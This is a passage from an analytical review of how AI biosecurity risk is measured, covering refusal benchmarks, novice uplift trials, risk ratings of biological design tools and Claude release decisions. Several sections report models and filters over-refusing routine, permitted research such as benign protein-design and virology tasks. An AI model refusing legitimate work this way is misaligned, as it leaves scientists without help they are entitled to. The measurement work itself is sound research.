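Some benchmarks are designed to measure refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which researchers from the companies American Wetware and LatchBio released in July 2026, tests both whether models block legitimate work and whether they help with something dangerous. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks for AI agents. The 61 routine tasks come from published research, and the other 46 are fictional requests that resemble research but conceal a hazard. The researchers ran every task three times on each of 16 configurations, which combined ten models from four companies with software that lets them act as agents.

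Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every configuration refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, whereas a well-calibrated system would refuse few routine tasks and many hazardous ones.

Configurations that refused more of the concealed hazards also refused more routine work. The correlation between the two rates was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. If safeguards detected the hazard itself, a company could make them catch many more concealed hazards without refusing much more routine work. The researchers infer from the correlation that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. Routine tasks in virology or toxicology are full of words such as "pathogen" that a filter may react to, whatever the scientist is doing.

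The correlation alone cannot prove this. Six of the models appear twice with different agent software, and models from one company share its safeguards, so there are far fewer than 16 independent results. The correlation of 0.91 could partly reflect that some companies are stricter than others about biology in general.

The stage at which refusals happened provides stronger evidence. The provider's filter may block a request, or the model may decline it after starting work. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. About ten in every eleven refusals therefore came from the filter, which had little more than the text of the request to go on, before the model began work on the biology. The same pattern held for most configurations. The 4% does not show how GPT-5.5 would behave with the filter switched off, because the model never received the tasks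 that the filter blocked. It refused roughly 7% of the tasks it did receive.

A model that reasons about the biology might do better than a filter. In a second version of the test, the agent judged whether somebody should accept or refuse each task, instead of doing the task. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. The gain is small, and the researchers call it preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that few real decisions were left to count. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of routine tasks, compared with 4% when it was doing the work, so telling a model to look for danger may make it more likely to refuse harmless tasks too.

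Another possibility is a better filter. Quan and colleagues trained a small safeguard classifier on biomedical text, which cut the predicted-risk rate on SPIKE-Bench to 0.5% or less for all 32 models. They report that it had little effect on harmless use. But it reads only the user's request, so it would probably struggle with the concealed hazards in *BioSecBench-Refusal* for the same reason existing filters do.

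The companies have since replaced several of the models in this test. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, which was among the strictest models tested. Anthropic has also revised its biology filter. The percentages describe products on sale in mid-2026 and may already be wrong for their successors.

### Why the refusal benchmarks disagree

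SecureBio's *BioTIER*, also from July 2026, asks direct questions instead of setting tasks for agents. Experts wrote 542 prompts: 398 that a model should refuse when an ordinary user asks, and 144 that it should always answer. Some of the 144 are deliberately close to the boundary between the two groups. Across 52 models, the share of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. No open-weight model scored above 47.1%.

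Most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, and also had the highest rate of correct refusals. Its mistakes were mainly on prompts near the boundary. The strictest models answered fewer harmless prompts than the others, but most of them still answered over 85%.

*BioTIER* also found that a model's refusals can change while its name stays the same. SecureBio tested four models in May 2026 and again in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on prompts it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all its refusals in July came from a filter that had blocked nothing in May. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%. The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Gemini's change is encouraging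 because it shows that a company can tighten its safeguards without blocking many more harmless questions. But refusal rates should be reported with the date of the test, because a regulator who relied on results from two months earlier could be badly misled.

A third benchmark suggests that over-refusal is much more common. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, and the prompts in each set differ only in the target protein. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from a serious pathogen in the borderline version, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls in the dual-use version. Comparing the three shows how a model responds to the target rather than to the type of work. Overall refusal rates for the 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, and three models refused more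 than half of the benign prompts.

Weidener and colleagues argue that the refusal rate ranks models in the wrong order. They propose measuring discrimination instead, which is the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would score 1, and one that refused both at the same rate would score 0. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate but scored only 0.04, because it refused 95.3% of dual-use prompts and 91.5% of benign ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by discrimination, scoring 0.79, because it refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and 3.0% of benign ones.

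The same measure shows that extra caution can make a model worse at separating dual-use prompts from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all the dual-use prompts and a third of the benign ones, for a score of 0.67. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also refused all the dual-use prompts but refused 76.6% of the benign ones, which lowered its score to 0.23. Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic's models came with the same stated reason. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests that the refusals were due more to a fixed policy or filter than to the model's case-by-case judgement.

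The table compares the three benchmarks and adds GPT-5.5, which all of them tested.

| Benchmark | Form of the tasks | Models | Legitimate or harmless tasks refused | Hazardous or dual-use tasks refused | Legitimate or harmless tasks refused by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BioSecBench-Refusal* | Research tasks for agents | 10, in 16 configurations | 7–74% | 1–62% | 44% |
| *BioTIER* | Direct questions | 52 | 0–24% | 6–96% | About 2% or less |
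| Weidener and colleagues | Protein-design requests | 19 | 0–92% | 0–100% | 58% |

The gap between 2% and 58% for one model is too wide to be chance. Differences in grading or changes to the model's safeguards between tests may explain some of it, but most of it probably comes from what each test counts as a legitimate request. The harmless prompts in *BioTIER* tend to be short and conceptual, while *RefusalBench* asks for working methods and *BioSecBench-Refusal* uses real analyses from fields where alarming vocabulary is normal. GPT-5.5 would rarely refuse a student's question about viruses, but it would often refuse a protein engineer's request, even one about an ordinary human protein.

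### How much caution is right

These benchmarks give every model the same prompts, so they are a good way to rank models by ability and to show whether models refuse riskier requests more often. They do not establish which requests a model should refuse, although some of their scores are based on assumptions about this.

The discrimination measure in *RefusalBench*, for example, counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, even though those prompts have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for help designing a protein that binds to a toxin, which might be the basis of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an explicitly harmful aim and no protective purpose, and recalculated the score with these in place of the dual-use prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.13 to 0.92, and that of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super rose from 0.06 to 0.89. Both models are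 poor at telling risky targets from safe ones but very good at recognising an openly harmful request. Whether they are well calibrated depends on whether a general chatbot should help with antidotes to dangerous toxins.

*BioTIER* sorts the prompts that models should not answer for ordinary users into two groups. It recommends that only specially vetted safety testers get answers to the 249 most dangerous, and that verified scientists with institutional oversight get answers to the other 149. Refusing one of those 149 would then be correct for an anonymous user but a mistake for a virologist whose identity the company has checked. *BioSecBench-Refusal* does not name a correct refusal rate. It argues that a consumer chatbot and a restricted platform for scientists should not have to meet the same standard, and that the acceptable level of risk depends on human values.

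The benchmarks also do not measure harm. *BioTIER* records whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was correct or usable, and SecureBio treats the result as an upper limit on access to information. In *RefusalBench*, nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave hedged, partial help with at least a tenth of them, but Weidener and colleagues did not analyse how useful that help was. Neither benchmark tests models against a user who keeps trying to get past the safeguards. Only trials with people can show whether the answers improve what someone can do.

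One company's good score may not mean much for overall safety, because a person whom one chatbot refuses can usually get some kind of answer from another. The least protected of the 52 models in *BioTIER* answered 95% of the prompts that it should have refused, and adding five other permissive models raised the share answered by at least one model only to 97.5%. The answer may be worse, since many of the more permissive models are open-weight, and open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones. *BioTIER* does not yet grade answers, so it cannot measure the difference.

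## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Uplift trials compare people who use an AI model with people who have only ordinary resources such as internet search. Without random assignment, the people who used AI might be more motivated or better at biology to begin with, and researchers could not separate that advantage from the model's effect.

To measure how much a model helps, a trial must compare how well people do with and without it. If 60% of participants succeed with a model, the uplift is large if 10% succeed without it and zero if 60% do. In a 2023 classroom exercise, students with no scientific training tested how far chatbots could help them plan a biological attack, and the organisers concluded that chatbots would make very dangerous pathogens accessible to many people. Peppin and colleagues point out that the exercise did not compare the chatbots' help with what people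 could find on the internet.

Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any results, because a trial that measures enough outcomes will usually show a difference in at least one of them by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes problems particular to AI trials, such as people in the comparison group using a chatbot anyway or a company updating its model during the trial. The guidelines recommend monitoring what participants use and keeping the model version the same throughout. They treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of model, task and users, not about AI in general.

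Two trials from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. RAND, a US research organisation, had 45 people work in teams on written plans for a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for GPT-4, using 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates. Neither trial found statistically significant uplift, but both tested models from 2023 and neither involved laboratory work.

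### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the companies' filters did not limit their help.

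Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no other teaching. For each task they were given a goal without instructions, and had to find a method and choose supplies from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The five tasks were standard techniques that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial cannot reproduce on its own. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

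The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost identical.

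Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the rates for each task.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (main outcome) | 5% | 7% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

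None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task was statistically significant (80% against 63%), but dropping people after random assignment makes the comparison less reliable. The model group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

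Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures, but were associated with a modest benefit. That is a fair reading, although the benefit appears mainly in partial progress and the pooled estimate, not in the outcome the trial was designed to measure.

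The trial was also less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants with access to the models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did no better at growing cells. Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

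### A computer-based study with a much larger effect

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight existing test sets, including VCT, *ABC-Bench* and LAB-Bench. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and with the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computing task each in one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

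Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, roughly three and a half times the 5% or so for novices without them. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with models divided by the odds without them.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight test sets. On VCT they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and about 22% for expert virologists. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign that safeguards caused them difficulty.

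On the eighth set, a long virology exercise, novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the key published paper at the start, so the models had much less to add. If so, uplift depends heavily on how good the comparison group's resources are, and someone who already has the right paper may gain little from a chatbot.

The study has weaknesses that make the exact size of the effect uncertain. The results on written questions come from only ten people, and the researchers alternated them between conditions by a fixed rule instead of at random. A few participants also found some of the questions online. But the effect is large and appears across very different test sets, so these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

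### Why both results can be right

Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, because they measure different things. A participant in a written test can copy out the model's answer, but a participant in a laboratory has to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and recover from it. The main outcome in Hong and colleagues' trial also required the same person to succeed at three tasks. If the tasks were independent, someone with an even chance at each would complete all three only one time in eight.

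The user's skill limited the benefit in both studies. Models working alone often outscored the novices they were assisting. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 61% and the novices 42%. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists such underuse as a known problem in uplift studies and discusses training participants as a remedy.

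The age of the models explains little of the difference, because both studies used mostly the same models, from the first half of 2025. Low statistical power explains some of the difference, since the laboratory trial could easily have missed a twofold improvement. But a fourfold improvement is outside the trial's confidence interval, so the effect in the laboratory was probably smaller.

Lack of manual skill only partly explains why the models didn't help novices more in the lab. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis focused on one core task that begins with planning at a computer, where a model should be most useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen the right materials, but many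 of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the practical stage with both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

On the original count, about one in five people who reached the practical stage properly prepared completed it; on the new count, the figure was 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues present this as an upper estimate, since the people who planned badly might also have failed at the bench. Even so, bad advice from the models appears to have stopped many participants before their manual skill was tested.

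### Whether the result still applies

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The next model can eliminate failures caused by wrong advice, but not those caused by poor manual skill.

The trial also gave some reason to doubt that inexperience is much of a safeguard. More than half of the people with only the internet grew human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience. Brent and McKelvey had made a similar criticism earlier. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even though they had free use of a laboratory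 and supplies that most people could not easily obtain.

Newer models still have weaknesses in laboratory judgement. In *LabBench*, a test unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that existing benchmarks may not capture the ambiguity of routine laboratory data.

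The largest newer trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested how much a pre-release model helped non-experts write plans for a fictional attack. It had 527 participants, about 140 of them in the biology part, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, decided beforehand that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale. The improvement had to meet this threshold both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

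Radiological planning met that standard, but biological planning did not. Yet the experts rated 19% of the model-assisted biology plans as showing expert-level instruction. A model can evidently give expert-quality explanations without making a novice's plan materially better than one based on internet research. The result shows that written tasks do not always produce the large effect that Zhang and colleagues found. A model can supply the correct answer to a test question, but a long plan can fail at any step. However, the strict double requirement could hide a real effect that appeared in only one kind of planning.

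Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small written trial that also found no significant difference. Its comparison group used another open model instead of the internet. That design can show whether one more open-weight release adds to what people can already download, but not how much either model helps compared with ordinary search. Reflection AI's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

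Active Site intends to repeat its own trial, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future work. Until somebody completes one, the 2025 result is weak evidence about whether late-2026 models help people. The success rates of people using only the internet should stay useful for longer, because later trials can use them as a baseline.

### When a benchmark and a trial disagree

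The case for basing access decisions on the trial is that it measures what a given kind of user can do with the model that they could not do before, which is what the decision depends on. High benchmark scores had led many specialists to expect more from the 2025 models than the laboratory trial found. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people for predictions before the results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

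The trial clearly contradicts the forecast that a quarter of novices with models would succeed. It does not rule out the forecast that models would roughly double the success rate, because a doubling is within the confidence interval. After the trial, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%, about double the original 0.3%.

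A laboratory trial can also test both benefit and hazard. Its tasks are ordinary procedures, so a model that helps a novice grow cells six days sooner would be just as useful to a student. An access rule based on benchmarks alone could withhold that help because of a danger the model does not increase.

The main argument for using a benchmark instead of a trial is that it takes less time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an account by Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti thinks cost is less of a barrier than people might assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But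 a benchmark is easy to rerun, whereas each trial needs new participants.

Trials may also underestimate what people can do with AI outside them. Participants may be slow to learn to use a model well, and Righetti notes that other developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, and relying on benchmarks for the releases in between. Companies would build safeguards before a trial showed the need for them, because good ones take months to develop. The plan depends on developers being able to tighten access after a bad result, so it doesn't suit open-weight models, whose developers would need convincing evidence before release.

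This seems the most workable arrangement, provided that a trial that finds uplift counts for more than one that finds none. Substantial uplift in a trial is a good reason to restrict a model even if its benchmark scores look harmless. A trial that finds no significant uplift justifies relaxing restrictions only if it was large enough to rule out the amount of uplift that would matter, and tested models and users similar to those in question. Hong and colleagues' trial does not meet those conditions for today's models, so high benchmark scores should still be a reason for caution.

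The answer also depends on who is being given access. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for each group of users and level of expertise. Trials with novices can help a company decide what to offer the general public, but they reveal little about the risk of giving a trained virologist fewer restrictions. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

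## Surveys and expert ratings of specialised biological tools

All the trials described so far tested language models. Halstead notes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that public attention has also gone mainly to chatbots, although specialised tools may pose greater risks. Universities build most of these tools and often give them away, so no company's release process covers them. The evidence on them consists mostly of expert ratings and of inventories that count the tools and record how developers release them.

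### How many tools have safeguards

Epoch AI built its database of 1,196 biological AI models for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. A search of three academic sources returned about 34,000 candidate papers. Language models removed the irrelevant ones and extracted each system's purpose, training data, accessibility and safeguards, with supporting quotations. Researchers annotated 72 notable models by hand, including highly cited ones and ones from prominent groups. The other 1,124 entries rely on the AI annotation, though a person checked every reported safeguard.

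Protein-engineering and small-molecule tools together make up about half of the database, while genetic-modification tools and general-purpose models account for 13% each. The United States and China produced most of the models, with the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland well behind. Of the models whose organisations Epoch AI could identify, 29% came from teams in more than one country, so a national rule might reach only some of a tool's developers.

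Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguard, and over half of those are leading language models. Safeguards are documented for 95% of the leading language models but only 1.4% of the other models, which is fewer than 20. Most of these rely on safety techniques added after training, and about a third were trained on data that excluded dangerous sequences. Only 6% filter requests or outputs during use, which is the main protection for chatbots. An earlier survey of 375 biological tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also found safeguards in just 3%.

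The true share of specialised tools with safeguards is probably a little higher, because checking the reported safeguards by hand removes false positives but doesn't find safeguards that the AI annotator missed or that developers described somewhere other than the paper. Even if the method had missed half of the safeguards, about 97% of the tools would still have none.

Some of the 97% of tools without safeguards have little need for them, such as a program that predicts whether a drug will dissolve. The tools with safeguards may not be safer, because Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards work and warns that users can easily remove some.

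Epoch AI also counted a test as a risk evaluation only if it specifically examined misuse potential, which excluded ordinary performance benchmarks. By that standard, 2.3% of the models had a risk-related evaluation before release and 2.5% had a risk assessment, and most of these were again leading language models. Papers that introduce a model nearly always report its performance, so if ordinary benchmarks counted, almost every developer could claim to have evaluated the risk.

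Few developers report their computing use, but the highest figure in the database for a biology-specific model is around 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed. The proposal would therefore have to rely on its other criterion, especially sensitive training data, to identify nearly all the specialised tools that need examining. Epoch AI thinks that the supply of good data limits these tools more than computing power does.

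### The Global Risk Index

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025 to identify the tools that deserve attention. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe. The team defined eight categories, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and collected 1,131 tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from a targeted search. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) The team shortlisted 367 that might have "frontier" capabilities and chose 57 of these to rate, aiming for a mix of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

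The team gave each of the 57 tools one rating for its misuse-relevant capabilities and another for its maturity and availability. They combined the two ratings into a composite score, which placed the tool in one of three bands.

| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

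According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine planners want similar predictions, as the VaxSeer example showed.

The Index treats performance as part of risk. A tool had to look technically advanced to be shortlisted, and its capabilities then counted again in the rating. Maturity also raises the score, though any scientist choosing a tool would look for it. Unlike a benchmark, the composite score includes availability, which affects who could misuse the tool. But it doesn't account for the tool's benefits or what particular attackers could do with it. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling as improvements for future assessments. A Red rating is therefore a good reason to study a tool, but it isn't enough to decide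 whether the developer should restrict it.

#### Openness and hazard

Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) are fully open source. Some of the overlap between "Red" and "open" comes from the scoring itself, because availability is one factor that raises a tool's score. The figure alone therefore can't show that developers are careless with the most hazardous tools.

Chan and colleagues report another result from the Index that is better evidence on that point. Across the 57 tools, misuse-relevant capability did not correlate with accessibility. If developers were restricting tools according to how much harm they could do, the more capable ones would be harder to get. With only 57 tools, the analysis could easily miss a weak relationship, but it should have detected a strong one.

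Openness also limits how a rating can be used. Eight of the tools in the Red band are open source, and access controls cannot be added to the copies people already have. The rating can still influence later versions of these tools and the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

### How much weight the ratings can bear

The team chose the 57 tools for how advanced they were and then for variety, so the Index doesn't imply that 23% of all biological tools are a serious concern. The 13 Red tools make up about 1% of everything the team collected, but the true share could be higher because nobody rated the other 310 tools on the shortlist. Both inventories probably omit tools that companies keep private. Epoch AI says it has little insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical firms build in-house.

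The results also depend on the raters. Specialists can disagree widely about AI and biology, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial with novices showed. Each band contains few tools, so a few disagreements would change the headline percentages. If a second panel moved three tools into the Red band, its share would rise from 23% to 28%, and if it moved three out, the share would fall to 18%. Agreement between raters would suggest that the ratings are consistent, but they could still be wrong because the raters may share a mistaken assumption.

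Outsiders can't easily repeat the ratings because the Index does not name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short hackathon project, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate precaution and follow it themselves. They wanted to find out which American and British rules cover the rated protein-engineering tools, but had to use a list drawn from Epoch AI's data instead. That list left out some influential protein models that Epoch AI classes as general-purpose. Secrecy is defensible because a public ranking of tools by hazard would help people who want to misuse them, but readers have to take the individual scores on trust. Epoch AI has similarly removed its safeguard data from the public database and offers it on request to people with a legitimate interest.

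#### Relying on published performance

Zakaria presents the ratings as a way to choose which tools to examine more closely through evaluations and red-teaming. Until those tests are done, raters have to rely largely on what developers have published about how well their tools perform.

Published performance can make a tool look more hazardous than it is. Chan and colleagues distinguish a series of easily confused achievements: predicting a protein's structure, designing a protein that works, generating a genome-length sequence, constructing a viable organism and producing one with hazardous properties. Success at one doesn't establish success at the next. For example, Evo 2 can generate very long DNA sequences, but Chan and colleagues cite studies in which those sequences failed to reproduce important features of natural genomes, such as their long-range organisation. They add that a sequence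 can be highly novel without being dangerous.

Developers usually test a tool on the job they built it for, which can hide a hazard because other people may later adapt the tool to something else. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database (253 of 1,196) is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, meaning somebody trained the existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Of these, 58 are based on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. A rating of the original model wouldn't necessarily apply to its fine-tuned versions.

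### How quickly expert judgements go out of date

Most of the 57 tools in the Index were less than 18 months old when the team studied them, so a list compiled 18 months earlier would have missed them. RAND describes existing assessments as "mostly static and descriptive" and is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that it will update continuously. A language model will process technical descriptions of new tools and flag some for expert review. This should make the ratings more current, but the first stage will depend even more on how developers describe their own work. The nonprofit NTI reported "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools in spring 2026. If that pattern continues, regular updates may be enough, but the field has also made some sudden advances.

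The National Academies report of 2025 has already been through one. Its committee judged harmful applications instead of individual tools, asking how much AI added to what people could already do. The answer varied with the complexity of the biology:

- Available tools could design or redesign simple molecules such as toxins, though any harm would probably be local.
- For making an existing pathogen more virulent, tools could model a few specific features. Poor data and the complexity of the interactions involved limited them beyond that.
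- No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

The last judgement went out of date fastest, because of the AI-designed bacterial viruses described earlier. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, treats the creation of novel viruses with AI as a reason to build layered defences now, before it is certain that AI can enable weapons.

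A narrower version of the committee's conclusion has held up better. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a commentary on the committee's report, quotes the report's finding that AI tools could not be used to design and build transmissible agents with epidemic or pandemic potential. The published work on bacterial viruses doesn't contradict this finding.

The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which developments should prompt a new assessment. Benchmarks serve as a first filter, and crossing a threshold triggers risk assessment and mitigation. The committee also wanted officials to monitor datasets, which would give an earlier warning than benchmarks because a model can't learn a relationship until somebody has collected the data. For example, if researchers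 established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials would check whether models could now predict virulence.

Deciding whether a development meets the condition still takes judgement. One of the committee's examples is a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one able to copy itself. The AI-designed viruses do replicate, but their designers started from a well-known natural virus, and Chan and colleagues cite a later study in which the working designs stayed close to known sequences. People could reasonably disagree about whether those results are novel or predictable enough. Since meeting the condition leads only to an assessment, it makes sense to read the condition broadly.

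### Rating a tool that an agent can operate

Many untrained people struggle to use specialised tools effectively because they may have to work from a command line, format the input correctly, write scripts and interpret technical output. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief describes how AI agents could take over this work. It cites a RAND assessment from June, which found that agents could already carry out the first steps of choosing and running biological tools.

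An agent could therefore change the risk from a tool even if the tool stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways this may happen. Agents may lower the barrier to entry, letting more people use existing abilities, and they may raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts combine tools into designs that would otherwise be impractical. The first effect weakens any rating that treats difficulty of use as protection. Zakaria makes the same point about the Index's subject, warning that technical complexity is not the same as safety and that connecting a tool to general-purpose AI fundamentally changes the risk.

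Availability ratings have a similar problem. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool using published papers and open-source software, or find another tool that does the same job. A tool that few people can obtain might then deserve a higher availability rating than its access restrictions alone would justify.

The brief draws on experts from the leading AI companies and from the wider safety and biosecurity field. It sets out possible routes to harm, but most of its claims are about what agents "may" do, and it does not estimate how much they add. It also leaves aside many defensive and analytic tools, so it is not a reason to raise every rating. Its main argument is still sound, because separate ratings of the language model and the design software would not have predicted how much the protein-design agent described earlier depended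 on its purpose-built environment.

The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to test agents and tools in combination, and suggests that some large AI developers are well placed to do it. This would move part of the work away from university groups, which can't know which agents people will later connect to their tools. The resulting ratings would not be permanent, because each new agent creates a new combination. Rating a tool on its own is still useful for deciding which combinations to test first. RAND is planning a calculator that will let developers estimate a tool's risk from its characteristics and their plans for deploying it, but says the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

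## How developers turned test results into release decisions

The developer decides whether to release a model to the public, often within days or weeks of the last tests and under a policy it wrote itself. Anthropic has described its decisions in unusual detail, so most of the published evidence concerns its Claude models.

### Claude Opus 4 and the "not ruled out" rule

Until May 2025, Anthropic released every Claude model under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) protections. It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded their parameters against opportunistic theft. Its safety policy required stronger protections, ASL-3, for a model that could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under ASL-3.

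Anthropic tested Opus 4 with uplift trials, expert red-teaming, long virology tasks and several question sets, including LAB-Bench. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that biosecurity experts graded the uplift trials, and that the company found participants performed significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models.

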